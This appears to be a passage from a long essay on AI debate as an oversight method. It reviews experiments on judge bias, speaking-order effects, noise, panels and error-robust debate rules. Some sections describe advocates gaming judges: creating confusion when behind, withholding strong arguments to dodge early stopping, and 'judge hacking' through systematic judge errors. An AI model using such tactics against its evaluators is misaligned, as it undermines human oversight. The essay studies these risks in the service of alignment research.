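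Online research didn't protect these people, even though it let them check facts, which readers of the supersonic debate couldn't do. They knew which answer the AI preferred before they started looking, and they seem to have found support for it. A debate between two copies of the AI removes that cue, because the AI argues both sides. A judge who wants to defer to it then has to rely on the arguments or on her own opinion. That is an improvement if she has no opinion, but if she has a mistaken one, she might have done better to defer to a system that is right 75% of the time.

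### Judges instructed to hold a belief

AI models may judge most debates in training, so Carro and colleagues repeated their experiments with AI judges weaker than the advocates. Without instructions about what to believe, these judges already answered most questions correctly before the debate, and debate did little to improve their accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. Gemma, a small Google model, fell from 72% to 48%.

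The researchers then told the judges to hold either the true general belief or the false one. Debate tended to push judges further toward whatever they had been told. With the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debates and 8% after, and GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 4% to 20%.

The judge became more certain of its own side after hearing equal advocates, which seems to fit the worry that its biases decide, but its instructions may also explain the result. They required the models to answer from the assigned point of view and also to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough, and Carro and colleagues accept that a model might see a conflict between the two. A model may therefore have kept its belief to follow its instructions, even if the opposing arguments were persuasive.

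Another explanation they give, which also applies to people, is that debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and much less when it has to overturn something she already believes. Most readers of the debate about supersonic flight, for example, lacked information that a mention of Concorde could supply.

### Opposing messages in politics

Political campaigns give people arguments from both sides, and political scientists have studied the effect using *frames*, messages that present an issue in terms of one consideration rather than another. For example, a planned rally by an extremist group can be presented as a matter of free speech or of public safety. In 2004, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault argued that earlier experiments had exaggerated the power of frames by showing people only one at a time. When people in their experiments saw both frames, the frames cancelled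 out, and people's choices matched the values they already held more closely.

In 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman measured the strength of frames by how persuasive people found them, which is not the same as how accurate they were. When they set strong frames against weak ones, the strong frames tended to win, even when the weak frame was repeated. Two strong frames on opposite sides largely offset each other.

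If two equally skilled advocates find equally strong frames, the judge's values decide, as Sniderman and Theriault would expect. But one side may have a stronger frame available, as with the sacrifice, whose costs are easier to picture than its benefits. The stronger frame gives that side an advantage even when skill is equal, and the advantage has no connection with being right.

Messages from both sides can also strengthen a prior attachment. *Reality Bites*, a study of how voters respond to frames and party cues, found that voters moved toward the position of the party they already supported, whichever direction the message pointed. The effect was clearest among voters who knew little about politics and supported the party most associated with the issue. For these voters, even hearing an argument against their prior leaning strengthened it.

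Even when people change their minds, they may do so more easily in one direction. When survey interviewers respond to people's opinions with counterarguments, between a third and a half switch sides on average, though the share in individual surveys ranges from a tenth to three fifths. People who begin by tolerating an unpopular group switch more often than people who begin by opposing it. If that pattern holds, two equally good advocates arguing about the group's rights would gradually make their audience less tolerant. This is the kind of unequal openness that is a problem in the simple model.

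Very few experiments, if any, have had two AI persuaders argue opposite sides of a policy question to the same person. The closest may be a 2024 experiment by Shi and others, which Carro and colleagues describe. People read debates on controversial issues that a language model had written for several characters. The debates changed people's beliefs no more than ordinary search results did, but they gave some protection to people with a strong tendency toward bias.

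The missing experiment would be simple to run by adding a second AI, arguing the other side, to Hackenburg and colleagues' method. If people return to their prior leanings, each person's rating of the policy will be close to what it was before the debate. If one side has the stronger frame, most people will move in the same direction, whatever they thought before. An average change of zero wouldn't by itself show that the advocates had cancelled out, because supporters and opponents could have moved further apart.

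### How firmly the judge holds the belief

A judge's initial confidence is a better predictor than political outlook of whether a debate will change their mind. In the COVID-19 debates, judges who started with the wrong answer corrected it 61.5% of the time if their confidence was 40 or less, half the time if it was between 40 and 70, and a third of the time if it was above 70. Some of these groups were small, but Carro and colleagues saw a weak trend in the same direction, with less confident judges gaining about four points more than confident ones. In political surveys, too, people with weakly held or uninformed opinions are the most likely to switch.

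Among the most confident judges in the COVID-19 study, a single advocate corrected more errors than a debate did (42% versus 33%), though this difference could be chance. The result is still plausible, because a confident judge who hears two advocates can listen to the one who agrees with her.

Confident judges who were right abandoned the correct answer less often after a debate (13%) than after hearing one advocate (27%). A debate that makes confident judges easier to correct might also make them easier to mislead, unless it corrects them by giving them something they can check.

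Our judge of the sacrifice, who starts at 30 out of 100, is 70% confident that the sacrifice is wrong. That puts her at the edge of the group in which a third of mistaken judges changed their answers. Facts could still change her mind. For instance, if she thinks that money invested for later centuries always disappears, an advocate might be able to show her a fund that has lasted for 300 years. But if she thinks that people who don't exist yet have no claim on her, we can't tell from these experiments how often she would change her mind.

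## Does the advocate who speaks last have the advantage?

Even a judge with no prior leaning on the sacrifice would have to hear the two advocates in some order. When they take turns, the one who speaks last makes a statement that the other can't answer. The advocate against the sacrifice might finish by claiming that the last fund of this kind collapsed within twenty years. If that is false, the other advocate may well be able to prove it, but has no turn left in which to do so.

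### What the last word is worth

A simple scoring game shows how much speaking last can matter. Advocates A and B take turns making three statements each, and A goes first. Every statement earns its advocate one point and removes the point the opponent just earned. B removes all three of A's points, but A can remove only B's first two, so B wins 1–0. If A could make one more statement, A would win 1–0. After three hundred statements each, the last speaker would still win 1–0.

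Real replies usually weaken a statement without completely refuting it. Suppose each statement is worth one point and each reply removes half the value of the statement before it. If A and B make three statements each and B speaks last, B wins by 2 to 1.5. B's lead stays at half a point however long the debate lasts, but the advantage of a better case grows with every statement. If each of A's statements is worth 1.2 points, B still wins a debate of three statements each, but A wins a debate of ten each.

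| Share of a statement's value that a reply removes | Score after 3 statements each (A–B) | Score after 10 statements each (A–B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6–3.0 | 12.0–10.0 |
| Half | 1.8–2.0 | 6.0–5.5 |
| 90% | 0.4–1.2 | 1.2–1.9 |
| All | 0–1.0 | 0–1.0 |

When replies remove 90%, A needs 46 statements to get ahead. This is a problem for the view that equal advocates cancel out. Strong rebuttal kept the merits ahead of manipulation in the simple model, but in this game, the better both advocates are at rebuttal, the less remains of every statement except the last.

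The game leaves out the opener's ability to answer its rival's closing statement in advance. An equally skilled opener can guess that statement, since it would probably say the same thing in the rival's position. But it can't prepare the judge for every possible closing, and the rival can choose one the opener didn't address.

### An AI judge favored the second speaker

Carro and colleagues tested the effect of order in their 2025 debates on moral dilemmas and disputed opinions. In simultaneous debates, neither advocate saw the other's argument for a round until both had written one. In sequential debates, the second advocate read the first one's argument before writing its own. Over three rounds, this lets the second advocate attack three arguments, while the first can attack only two.

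The four models met in six pairings, with 290 sequential debates per pairing. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 debates in each pairing, and more than about 162 wins would be unlikely by chance. The second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings. The exception was OpenAI's o3 against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76% of the debates. Speaking order can change fewer results when one advocate is much stronger, so speaking last may matter most when the advocates are equally strong.

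Some of this advantage may have come from the answers that the second speakers defended. The opener chose its answer to suit a description of the judge that the judge never received, and the second speaker had to defend the other one. Each pair then debated the question again with the other model opening. If both models preferred the same answer, the opener defended it in both debates and the second speaker defended its rival. A judge who liked the rival answer better would then have seemed to favor whoever spoke second. Carro and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by having the opener defend each answer in half of the debates on every question.

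The format also changed which models were evenly matched. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o were almost even in the sequential debates, within six Elo points of each other. In the simultaneous debates GPT-4o was 53 points ahead, which gives it about a 58% chance of beating Gemini.

### Human readers favored the first speaker

Readers of the detective debates instead favored the advocate who spoke first. Liu and colleagues report that readers picked the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. In the plain debates, which few people read, the figures were 75% and 32%. The second advocate had the last word in every debate, but that doesn't seem to have helped.

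However, each story had a single speaking order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the result could mean that the two stories where the accuser spoke first were easier. One way to check is to compare the debate readers with people who had read the full stories on the website they came from. In the table, the website figure is the culprit's share of the guilty votes for the two suspects debated, the culprit and one innocent suspect. The last column covers the 242 debate readers whose written explanations the researchers analyzed.

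| Story | The culprit's accuser spoke | Website votes for the culprit | Debate readers who chose the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing quarterback | First | 84% | 72% |
| The diamond necklace | First | 53% | 66% |
| The missing briefcase | Second | 58% | 29% |
| The leprechaun's trophy | Second | 86% | 51% |

Website readers did about equally well on the two pairs of stories, averaging 68% and 72%. Debate readers did much worse than website readers on both stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke second. This makes a real first-speaker advantage more likely. But the debates presented only selected clues, and the selection may have hurt the true side more in some stories than in others. Four stories are too few to rule that out.

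### Why the experiments might disagree

The most obvious difference is how the judges first learned the facts. The detective readers didn't know the story, and they first read one side's retelling of it, built from facts that suited that side. By the time they read the second advocate's version, they already had a picture of the crime. In the moral debates, the question described the situation, so the first advocate had less chance to shape how the judge understood it.

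The closing statements also followed different rules. In the detective debates, debaters could reinterpret evidence in their last speeches but couldn't introduce new evidence. The moral debates had no such rule, so the second speaker could save a new argument for the end.

The judges also differed. An AI judge receives the whole transcript as one text, and the order of a text can affect a language model even when it contains no rebuttals. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and others that placed independently written opinions in different positions in a model's input. Later opinions had more influence on the outcome. This could explain part of the second speaker's advantage before an AI judge, but it wouldn't apply to people in the same way.

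In their own experiments, Xu and colleagues found the opposite effect in a different setting. Two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model discussed multiple-choice questions for four rounds, then decided by majority vote. When the two sides started with different answers and the group adopted one of them, it adopted the stronger model's answer 80% of the time if that model spoke first and 59% if it spoke last. The group was also slightly more accurate when the stronger model spoke first (68.8% against 66.4%).

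The first speaker's advantage seems to arise partly because these models could change their minds. When Xu and colleagues instructed the stronger model to be less agreeable, it recovered nearly half of the influence it had lost by speaking last. Advocates with assigned sides never give way to each other, so a debate removes this source of the advantage, though the judge may still settle on an early answer.

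An opener's influence may also wear off. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), AI agents playing a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral party discussed abortion, climate change and gun violence. All of them started further to the right when the Republican spoke first and further to the left when the Democrat did. By the concluding remarks, their attitudes tended to be the same regardless of who spoke first.

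### Time between the statements

Psychologists have found contradictory order effects for a century. In 1925 Frederick Hansen Lund gave college students two documents on opposite sides of a controversial issue, and the one they read first influenced them more. A 1950 study found the reverse. The encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects* reports that in the 1950s some studies by Carl Hovland's group at Yale found an advantage for the first message, some for the last and some for neither.

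In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed that timing could explain part of the disagreement. According to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, they used an edited transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer, with each side's evidence grouped together. They varied when participants received each side's case and when they gave their judgment. According to Changing Minds' *Recency effect*, the first message had the advantage when the second followed immediately and participants judged a week later. The last message had the advantage when a week separated the two and participants judged immediately after the second.

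Forgetting explains the second result well, because the opening message had faded by the time participants gave their judgment. In 2010 Dennis Chong and James Druckman found something similar with political messages. Competing messages neutralized each other when people received them together, but when days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest one. People who thought carefully about each message as it came were the exception, holding more stable opinions and giving more weight to earlier messages.

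A debate in one sitting with an immediate verdict avoids both of the delays that Miller and Campbell studied, and an AI judge with the full transcript doesn't have to rely on memory. The risk of an order effect is greater outside a formal debate. If two superhuman advisers spend months talking to the same voter, their arguments may balance overall, but whichever adviser talks to her the night before the election has an advantage.

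### What advocates reveal when they take turns

Economists have studied how speaking order affects both the judge and the evidence advocates produce. In the earlier dam example, the advocate for draining opened with a slanted test that flagged all 30 unsafe dams and 28 safe ones.

Suppose the advocate for safety moves second, and the debate ends there. It can retest the 58 condemned dams with a slanted test of its own, which clears all 28 safe dams and 28 of the 30 unsafe ones. The judge knows about the slant and calculates that a cleared dam is 50% likely to be unsafe, which isn't enough for her to drain it. She drains only the other two dams, so 28 unsafe ones remain in use.

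An advocate for draining who foresees this can get 30 dams drained instead of two by opening with a perfectly accurate test. The judge then knows which 30 dams are unsafe, and nothing the other side reveals can change her mind. The rival's chance to reply has forced the opener to be honest, so speaking last no longer gives the rival an advantage.

This fits a result in *Sequential Bayesian persuasion* (Wu, 2023), which models advocates who speak in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones revealed. Wu proves that the model always has an equilibrium in which at most one advocate reveals anything of substance. A closer who reveals nothing may therefore still have influence, because its ability to reply may have affected what the opener revealed.

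*Sequential persuasion* (Li and Norman, 2021) finds that taking turns can't produce a more informative outcome than revealing evidence simultaneously. It also finds that extra turns for anyone but the first speaker don't change the outcome, which suggests that a long exchange between perfect strategists is no better than a short one. Adding an advocate at the beginning never makes the outcome less informative. The position matters, because *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders* (Li and Norman, 2018) gives cases in which an additional advocate reduces the information revealed when the advocates don't speak simultaneously.

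The opener in the dam example was safe because it could settle the question completely, which few openers can do in a moral debate. The example also assumes a judge who updates her beliefs correctly. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das (2025) study a judge who moves only part of the way from her old belief to the one the evidence justifies. They show that a single advocate can often gain by presenting evidence to her in stages, which never helps with a judge who updates correctly.

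A judge like this also favors the last speaker. Suppose she starts with 50% confidence in A's side and always moves half of the way to the confidence the evidence justifies. A makes a case strong enough to justify 80%, so she moves to 65%. B then makes an equally strong case, which would bring a perfect judge back to 50%, but she ends at about 48%. If each case is instead strong enough on its own to justify 99% confidence, she goes up to about 75% and then down to 39%. Her caution hurts the first speaker more as the two equal cases get stronger.

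### Taking the last word away

The simplest remedy, which most AI debate researchers use, is to have both advocates write simultaneously. In the scoring game where a reply removes a whole point, simultaneous statements produce a 1–1 draw. But both final statements go unanswered, and the judge still has to read one of them first. Banning new evidence in the last round, as Liu and colleagues did, limits the damage, but an advocate can still misdescribe the old evidence.

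Another remedy is to let the judge question the advocates, as in the COVID-19 debates, and to let her ask the last question. If the closing advocate has claimed that an earlier fund collapsed, the judge can ask the opponent whether that is true. But the opponent's answer then becomes the last word, unless she has both advocates reply at the same time. She also has to notice which claim needs checking, and a superhuman closing advocate would choose a claim that seems not to need it. This remedy works best when her question leads to something she can look up, because then neither advocate has the last word.

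Researchers can also swap the speaking order. With simultaneous statements, they can show the judge the same statements in the opposite order. With sequential statements, the advocates must debate again, because each reply depends on what came before it. An AI judge can hear the second version with no memory of the first, but a human judge would remember it, so a different person has to hear the second version.

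Swapping the speaking order makes the contest fair to the advocates, but it doesn't make any particular verdict more reliable. Suppose order alone produced the gap in the detective debates, and readers are right 63% of the time when the true side speaks first and 41% when it speaks second. If half of the readers see each order, neither side gains from the order overall, and 52% of the verdicts are right.

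A stricter rule would give every case to two readers, one for each speaking order, and accept a verdict only when they agree. They would agree on about 48% of cases and be right in about 54% of those. When they disagree, the organizer has good reason to distrust both verdicts but still doesn't know which answer is correct.

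## How much of the verdict is chance, and would more judges help?

Two judges can disagree about a debate even when both hear the advocates in the same order. One may be tired, or an example may remind her of her own family. Such accidents rarely change the verdict when one advocate is far stronger, but they can decide it when the advocates are equally strong.

### Adding luck to the model

In the simple model, each advocate's push depended only on its skill and on the judge's openness to that side. Luck also affects how well a push works. The story about the daughter's piano lessons may overwhelm a judge who had to give up the piano as a child, but leave another unmoved. If a more skilled advocate tells the story better, the difference between the two judges' reactions grows.

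We can include this by giving each advocate's push a random part that averages zero and is unrelated to the other advocate's. Its *standard deviation*, the typical size of the variation, is 0.5*s*, where *s* is the skill both advocates share. Let the judge's own noise have a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that she has no prior leaning and is equally open to both sides. If all the random parts follow the bell-shaped normal curve, the side with the better case wins with probability

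Φ(*R*/√(1 + 0.5*s*²)).

Here *R* is the strength of the merits, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls less than *x* standard deviations above its average. Under the square root, the 1 comes from the judge's noise, and the luck of each advocate adds 0.25*s*². With merits of 0.5, the results are:

| Skill of both advocates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
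| Better side wins | 69% | 66% | 61% | 55% | 53% |

The first figure is higher than the 62% in the basic model because the noise there is larger, with a standard deviation of about 1.8.

In this version, only the merits favor either side, yet at a skill of 10 the verdict is close to a coin toss. The two advocates' pushes are equal on average, but in any one hearing A's best example may succeed while B's fails, or the reverse. This luck hardly matters when one advocate is much stronger. For example, at a skill of 1, if the side with the better case also had a push 3 units larger than its rival's, it would lose only about one hearing in 500.

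No amount of luck can make the worse side the favorite, but bias can. At a skill of 10, a judge who was easier to manipulate toward B ruled for the better side only 18% of the time. Luck is also easy to detect, because two separate hearings of the same case would agree only about half the time at that skill, while a strongly biased judge repeatedly gives the same wrong verdict.

The table holds the merits fixed as skill grows, which may again be unfair to skilled advocates. If the merits also grow in proportion to skill, the better side's chances rise from 66% at a skill of 1 and level off at about 76%, because luck grows just as fast. If the merits grow with the square root of skill, its chances are 59% at a skill of 10 and keep falling toward 50%.

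Superhuman advocates might also be better at predicting which example will work on a particular judge, which would make their pushes both stronger and more reliable. If the random part of each push stayed at 0.5 as advocates became more skilled, the better side would still win 66% of the time. Nobody has measured whether stronger persuaders have more variable effects on the same person, so we don't know which version is closer to the truth.

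### Confusion helps the losing side

Kovařík and Carey noted that a losing advocate has a reason to complicate a debate. An ice hockey team that is a goal behind near the end of a game often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker for a similar reason. This makes both teams more likely to score, which helps the team that was probably going to lose.

Suppose the better side has an advantage of 1 on the merits and the total noise in the verdict has a standard deviation of 1. The worse side then wins 16% of the time. If its advocate gives the judge no good reasons but causes enough confusion to add a second source of noise with a standard deviation of 3, it wins 38% of the time.

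The advocate that is ahead wants clarity and is just as skilled as its opponent. But clearing up a confusing point takes longer than raising one, so I expect the advocate that is behind to create more confusion than its opponent can remove.

One remedy Kovařík and Carey suggest is for the judge to stop the debate as soon as the losing side can no longer catch up. The judge can do this when the pieces of evidence are independent and the advocates present their strongest evidence first. For example, if the losing advocate's latest argument was worth 0.4 and the advocate has three turns left, it can add at most 1.2. If it is 1.5 behind, the judge can stop the debate. However, an advocate that expects to rely on confusing the judge later could hold back its strong arguments to keep the judge from stopping early.

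Kovařík and Carey also mention letting the judge ignore a suspicious or uninformative debate. This would still reward the side that caused the confusion, because no verdict is better than a loss, unless the judge rules against that side. Identifying that side could take a second debate about whether an advocate is arguing fairly, which they say may be harder to judge than the original question.

An advocate can gamble deliberately only if it knows it is losing, and language models seem to be bad at judging that. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models and had each debater privately estimate its chance of winning after every speech. The average estimate rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at least 75% confident of winning. Even when models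 debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate rose to 57%.

This is only weak reassurance, because training that rewards winning could teach an advocate to create confusion when that helps it win, even if it cannot accurately estimate its chances.

### Judges who disagree about the same case

Prasad and Nguyen also had a panel of six AI judges decide each of the 60 debates. The judges read the transcripts separately, with long instructions to weigh logic and evidence and ignore style. They were unanimous in 23 debates, or 38.3%. One judge dissented in 11 debates and two in 19, and the panel split evenly in the remaining 7.

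The panel had two copies of each of three models. If both copies of each model had always agreed, the number of dissenters would always have been zero or two. In 18 of the 60 debates there were one or three dissenters, so identical judges reached opposite verdicts in at least 30% of the debates. Prasad and Nguyen also report that identical debates sometimes received different verdicts. These differences are noise, because neither the debate nor the judge had changed.

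The panel also gave the win to the side opposing the motion in 71.7% of the 60 debates, although Prasad and Nguyen had tried to write balanced motions and had let each model argue both sides about equally often. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. The judges may have been biased toward the opposition, or the opposition may have had the better case on several of the six motions. Prasad and Nguyen couldn't tell which, because they had no correct answers or human expert verdicts to compare with. They didn't rely on the panel for their main findings.

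Human judges vary too. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on courts and AI, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) say that studies of asylum and immigration cases have found extreme variation between judges even when courts assign the cases at random. One of these studies is *Refugee Roulette* (2007) by Ramji-Nogales and colleagues. Random assignment gives each judge a similar mix of cases on average, so if one judge still grants asylum far more often than another, the difference must come from the judges. An applicant's chance of getting asylum then depends partly on which judge they happen to be assigned.

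Only some of this variation is noise, since a consistently strict judge would give the same verdict if she heard the case again. But an applicant who doesn't know which judge will hear the case faces both the noise and the differences between judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also point out that a strict judge may prefer one kind of mistake to another. In bail cases, for example, she may think it is worse to release someone dangerous than to jail someone harmless.

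Other evidence suggests that inconsistency makes decisions worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of American bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who trained a program to predict what the judges themselves would decide. The program was better at reducing crime than the judges it imitated, probably because it learned their usual pattern and left out their day-to-day variation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite evidence that judges are sometimes less likely to rule one way if they have just ruled that way in another case, even though the earlier ruling has nothing to do with the merits.

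Asylum and bail hearings show that training and experience don't make judges interchangeable. But we can't use them to estimate how often AI debates would end in different verdicts, because they aren't debates between equally skilled advocates.

### When a majority does better than its members

If noise is the problem, the obvious remedy is to ask more judges. The *Condorcet jury theorem* describes when this works. Suppose each judge has the same chance of being right, their errors are independent, and the majority decides. If that chance is above half, adding judges makes the majority more accurate, and a large enough panel is almost always right. If it is below half, adding judges makes the majority less accurate.

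| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 53% of the time | 54% | 58% | 73% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 25% | 2% |

The middle row corresponds to the model with luck at a skill of 10. Adding judges helps there, but slowly, and it would take about 450 of them for the majority to be right 90% of the time.

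Even this assumes that the luck lies entirely in how each judge reacts. Some of it may lie in the debate itself, for example if one advocate happens to think of a brilliant reply. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies can argue the same case well one day and badly the next. That luck affects every judge who reads the same transcript. If all the random pushes in the statistical model came from the transcript, the better side would still win only 53% of the time, however many judges were on the panel. To average out the luck, organizers would have to run the debate many times, with a new judge each time.

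A shared bias is worse, because a panel strengthens its effect. The judge who is easier to manipulate toward B rules for the better side 18% of the time. If eleven judges shared her weakness but their noise were independent, their majority would do so less than 1% of the time.

In practice, judges might share a weakness on only some questions. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on 70% of the questions, but a shared weakness lowers that to 20% on the rest. One judge is then right 62% of the time, and a panel of eleven is right about 70% of the time. Adding ninety more judges would still leave it at about 70%. On the questions where the judges share a weakness, the panel would almost always be wrong, often by a large majority that would look like strong evidence.

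### Panels of people and panels of AI models

Carro and colleagues tested panels in their 2026 debates about little-known technologies. They sorted 216 readers into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident readers' votes raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

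The jury theorem would predict most of the difference between these gains of about 19 points and the smaller rise, from 48% to 59%, among individual readers. If their errors were independent, groups of three such readers would be right 47% of the time before the debate and 63% afterwards, because majority voting lowers accuracy that starts below 50% and raises accuracy that starts above it. So after the debate a panel of three was roughly four points more accurate than a single reader, and the rest of its apparent advantage came from a lower starting point.

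The weighted vote beat the simple majority by only two groups out of 72, which could easily be chance. There is some other evidence that judges who are more confident after a debate are more often right. Among the readers Carro and colleagues analyzed for this purpose, 61% were right overall, but 74% of those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were. Raising the cutoff to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and left just 28% of the verdicts. Weighting votes by confidence could become dangerous, though, if advocates learned to make judges feel certain. Consultancy had already raised participants' confidence without making them more accurate.

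Discussing the debate didn't help readers judge it. In one experiment, small groups talked for three to ten minutes while a researcher kept the discussion going. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Among readers who had started with the false general belief about the technology, average confidence rose from 63 to 68 during the discussion, while accuracy stayed at 48%. In another experiment, each participant discussed the debate with two AI models arguing opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference well within the range of chance.

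Panels of AI judges gained less from voting. Carro and colleagues used three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and told each copy to hold either the true general belief or the false one. With three judges, the majority was right 50.5% of the time before the debates and 53.8% afterwards, while the accuracy of weighted voting rose from 52.5% to 55.3%. Neither gain was statistically significant, and seven judges were not reliably better than three.

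In half of the experiment's panels, the researchers told most of the judges to hold the false belief, and the copies usually gave answers that fitted their instructions. A majority vote that follows the instructions will be right about half the time, whatever the advocates say. The experiment demonstrates well that voting preserves a shared error, but we can conclude little from it about AI judges whose errors are less alike.

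When Carro and colleagues required the AI judges to agree on one answer, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, a drop that was probably not due to chance. Judges in the minority mostly gave way to the majority. During the discussion, 54% of minority judges changed their answer, compared with 5% of majority judges. Without the requirement to agree, the figures were 25% and 8%.

Minority judges who were right also gave way more often than those who were wrong. In panels of three identical models, 25.8% of the correct minority judges abandoned their answer, while 17.7% of the incorrect ones switched to the correct answer. The correct judges were also more confident on average. This seems to count against the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for confidence. The judges were also trying to persuade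 each other, which is a different task from hearing two advocates.

### Judges with different blind spots

Carro and colleagues also tried panels drawn from five different AI models, with different invented personal backgrounds. In panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas in panels of identical models accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Minority judges with the correct answer were also less likely to abandon it in the mixed panels. Only 11.1% did, while 27.8% of minority judges with the wrong answer corrected it. The models and the backgrounds changed together, so we don't know which helped.

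Adding judges should help more when their weaknesses differ. The judges who are each right 62% of the time are held to that rate by a weakness on 30% of the questions. If they all share the same weakness, no panel of them can be right more than about 70% of the time. If each judge's weakness affects a different, randomly chosen 30% of the questions, a panel of eleven is right about 80% of the time and a panel of 101 about 99%.

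*Judge hacking* means winning by learning to exploit a judge's errors, usually through training against that judge. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, shows that systematic errors could let dishonest advocates win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk. An argument that fools most members of a varied jury is harder to find than one that fools a single judge.

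How much harder a diverse jury is to manipulate than a single judge depends on what its members have in common. Judges from many countries and professions may differ in their politics and knowledge and still respond more strongly to a named child than to a statistic. An advocate trained against a whole jury would be rewarded for finding the weaknesses that most of its members share, so diversity should protect least against the tricks that training is most likely to discover.

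Carro and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Their advocates defended fixed statements, so the results show only how panels do on average. Voudouris and colleagues argue that a jury should also be reliable on the worst claims an advocate could steer it toward. A jury that judges 99% of ordinary claims correctly is of little use if skilled advocates can always find the other 1%.

### Arguments that survive wrong answers

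Irving suggested a rule for this problem in a 2025 post for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In longer versions of debate, the advocates break a question into many smaller ones, and a person answers only a few of them. Irving's rule allows some of the person's answers to be wrong, without anyone knowing which, as long as the share of wrong answers is small, for example at most 1%.

One advocate argues that a claim is true, and the other tries to defeat it. The opposing advocate may replace some of the person's answers with any answers it likes before they count. It must choose which answers to replace by a fixed rule that applies to no more than 1% of the questions. If both advocates have unlimited ability, the advocate for the claim can win only with an argument that survives errors on any 1% of the questions.

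Suppose there are a thousand possible questions, so that the opponent can overturn ten answers. An argument that needs all five of its answers to be right will fail, because the opponent has to overturn only one. An argument that rests on a majority of 41 separate answers, all favorable, will succeed, because 31 of them remain. Like the method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the rule protects against hidden errors but fails to establish some true claims that have only fragile support.

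The opponent's rule for rejecting answers could be far too long to write down. Irving's solution is to use a saved copy of the opponent, as in Barnes and Christiano's method, to decide whether to reject a given answer, starting from the same state each time. The organizers can test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many answers. Irving admits that the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, which is a weakness of this approach.

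Irving also doubts that the 1% has a clear meaning, since it depends on whether we count the questions people normally face or the ones that trained advocates put to the judge. Advocates might steer every debate toward strange questions that make up much less than 1% of the normal ones. A judge could then be right on 99% of normal questions and wrong in every debate. The organizers can observe which questions the advocates ask, but they would still have to assume that the judge answers most of those correctly.

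In the comments on the post, AI safety researcher Wei Dai objected that nobody could measure the share of errors, because checking the judge's answers requires knowing the correct ones, and we don't know them for many of the questions we would want to ask. Irving replied that we can sometimes get better answers by using more resources, such as giving a team of experts more time, and then compare those answers with the judge's. He added that this also requires knowing which questions to count, which is hard.

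Comparing a judge's answers with those of a team of experts would probably catch errors caused by haste or ignorance, but it would miss errors that the experts share, such as being moved too much by named children.

Irving also suggested choosing the percentage by trial. Developers would raise it until the rule began to prevent useful work, then lower it a little. He conceded that this option "isn't amazing." Developers would learn which rule is the strictest that still allows useful work, but not whether the judge makes fewer errors than that rule allows. If the judge is wrong 3% of the time and the strictest workable rule allows 1%, they would not discover the problem this way.

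Another difficulty, raised in the comments, is that the questions bearing on any one subject may be a tiny share of all questions, so the opponent could reject every relevant answer and still stay within its limit. Questions about what we owe to people in later centuries, for example, are surely less than 1% of the questions people normally answer. If the limit applies to errors across all those questions, the advocate against the sacrifice could overturn every answer that supports it, and the advocate for the sacrifice would lose however good its case was. Counting only questions on the same subject would prevent this, but the organizers would then need to know how often the judge is wrong about that subject.

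## Do verdicts get better or worse as both advocates grow stronger?

Nobody can yet stage a debate between two superhuman advocates, but researchers can strengthen both sides step by step while keeping the judge the same. If the judge's verdicts become more accurate, the extra skill is helping the advocates give good reasons more than it is helping them manipulate the judge, and if the verdicts become less accurate, the reverse is true. The cleanest test has each advocate debate a copy of itself, so that both sides gain skill equally.

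### When only the advocates can read the story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* ran this test in 2024. The questions were about science-fiction stories, typically around 5,000 words long, that only the advocates could read. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. The advocates wrote simultaneously for three rounds, with up to 150 words per round, and could quote the story. A program marked each quotation that matched the text, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those.

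| What the judge had | AI judge was right | Human judges were right |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 48% | 60% |
| One advocate (consultancy) | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 93% | about 89% |

The last human figure comes from an earlier group of readers. Debate brought human judges, who had seen only quotations from the story, close to the accuracy of people who had read all of it.

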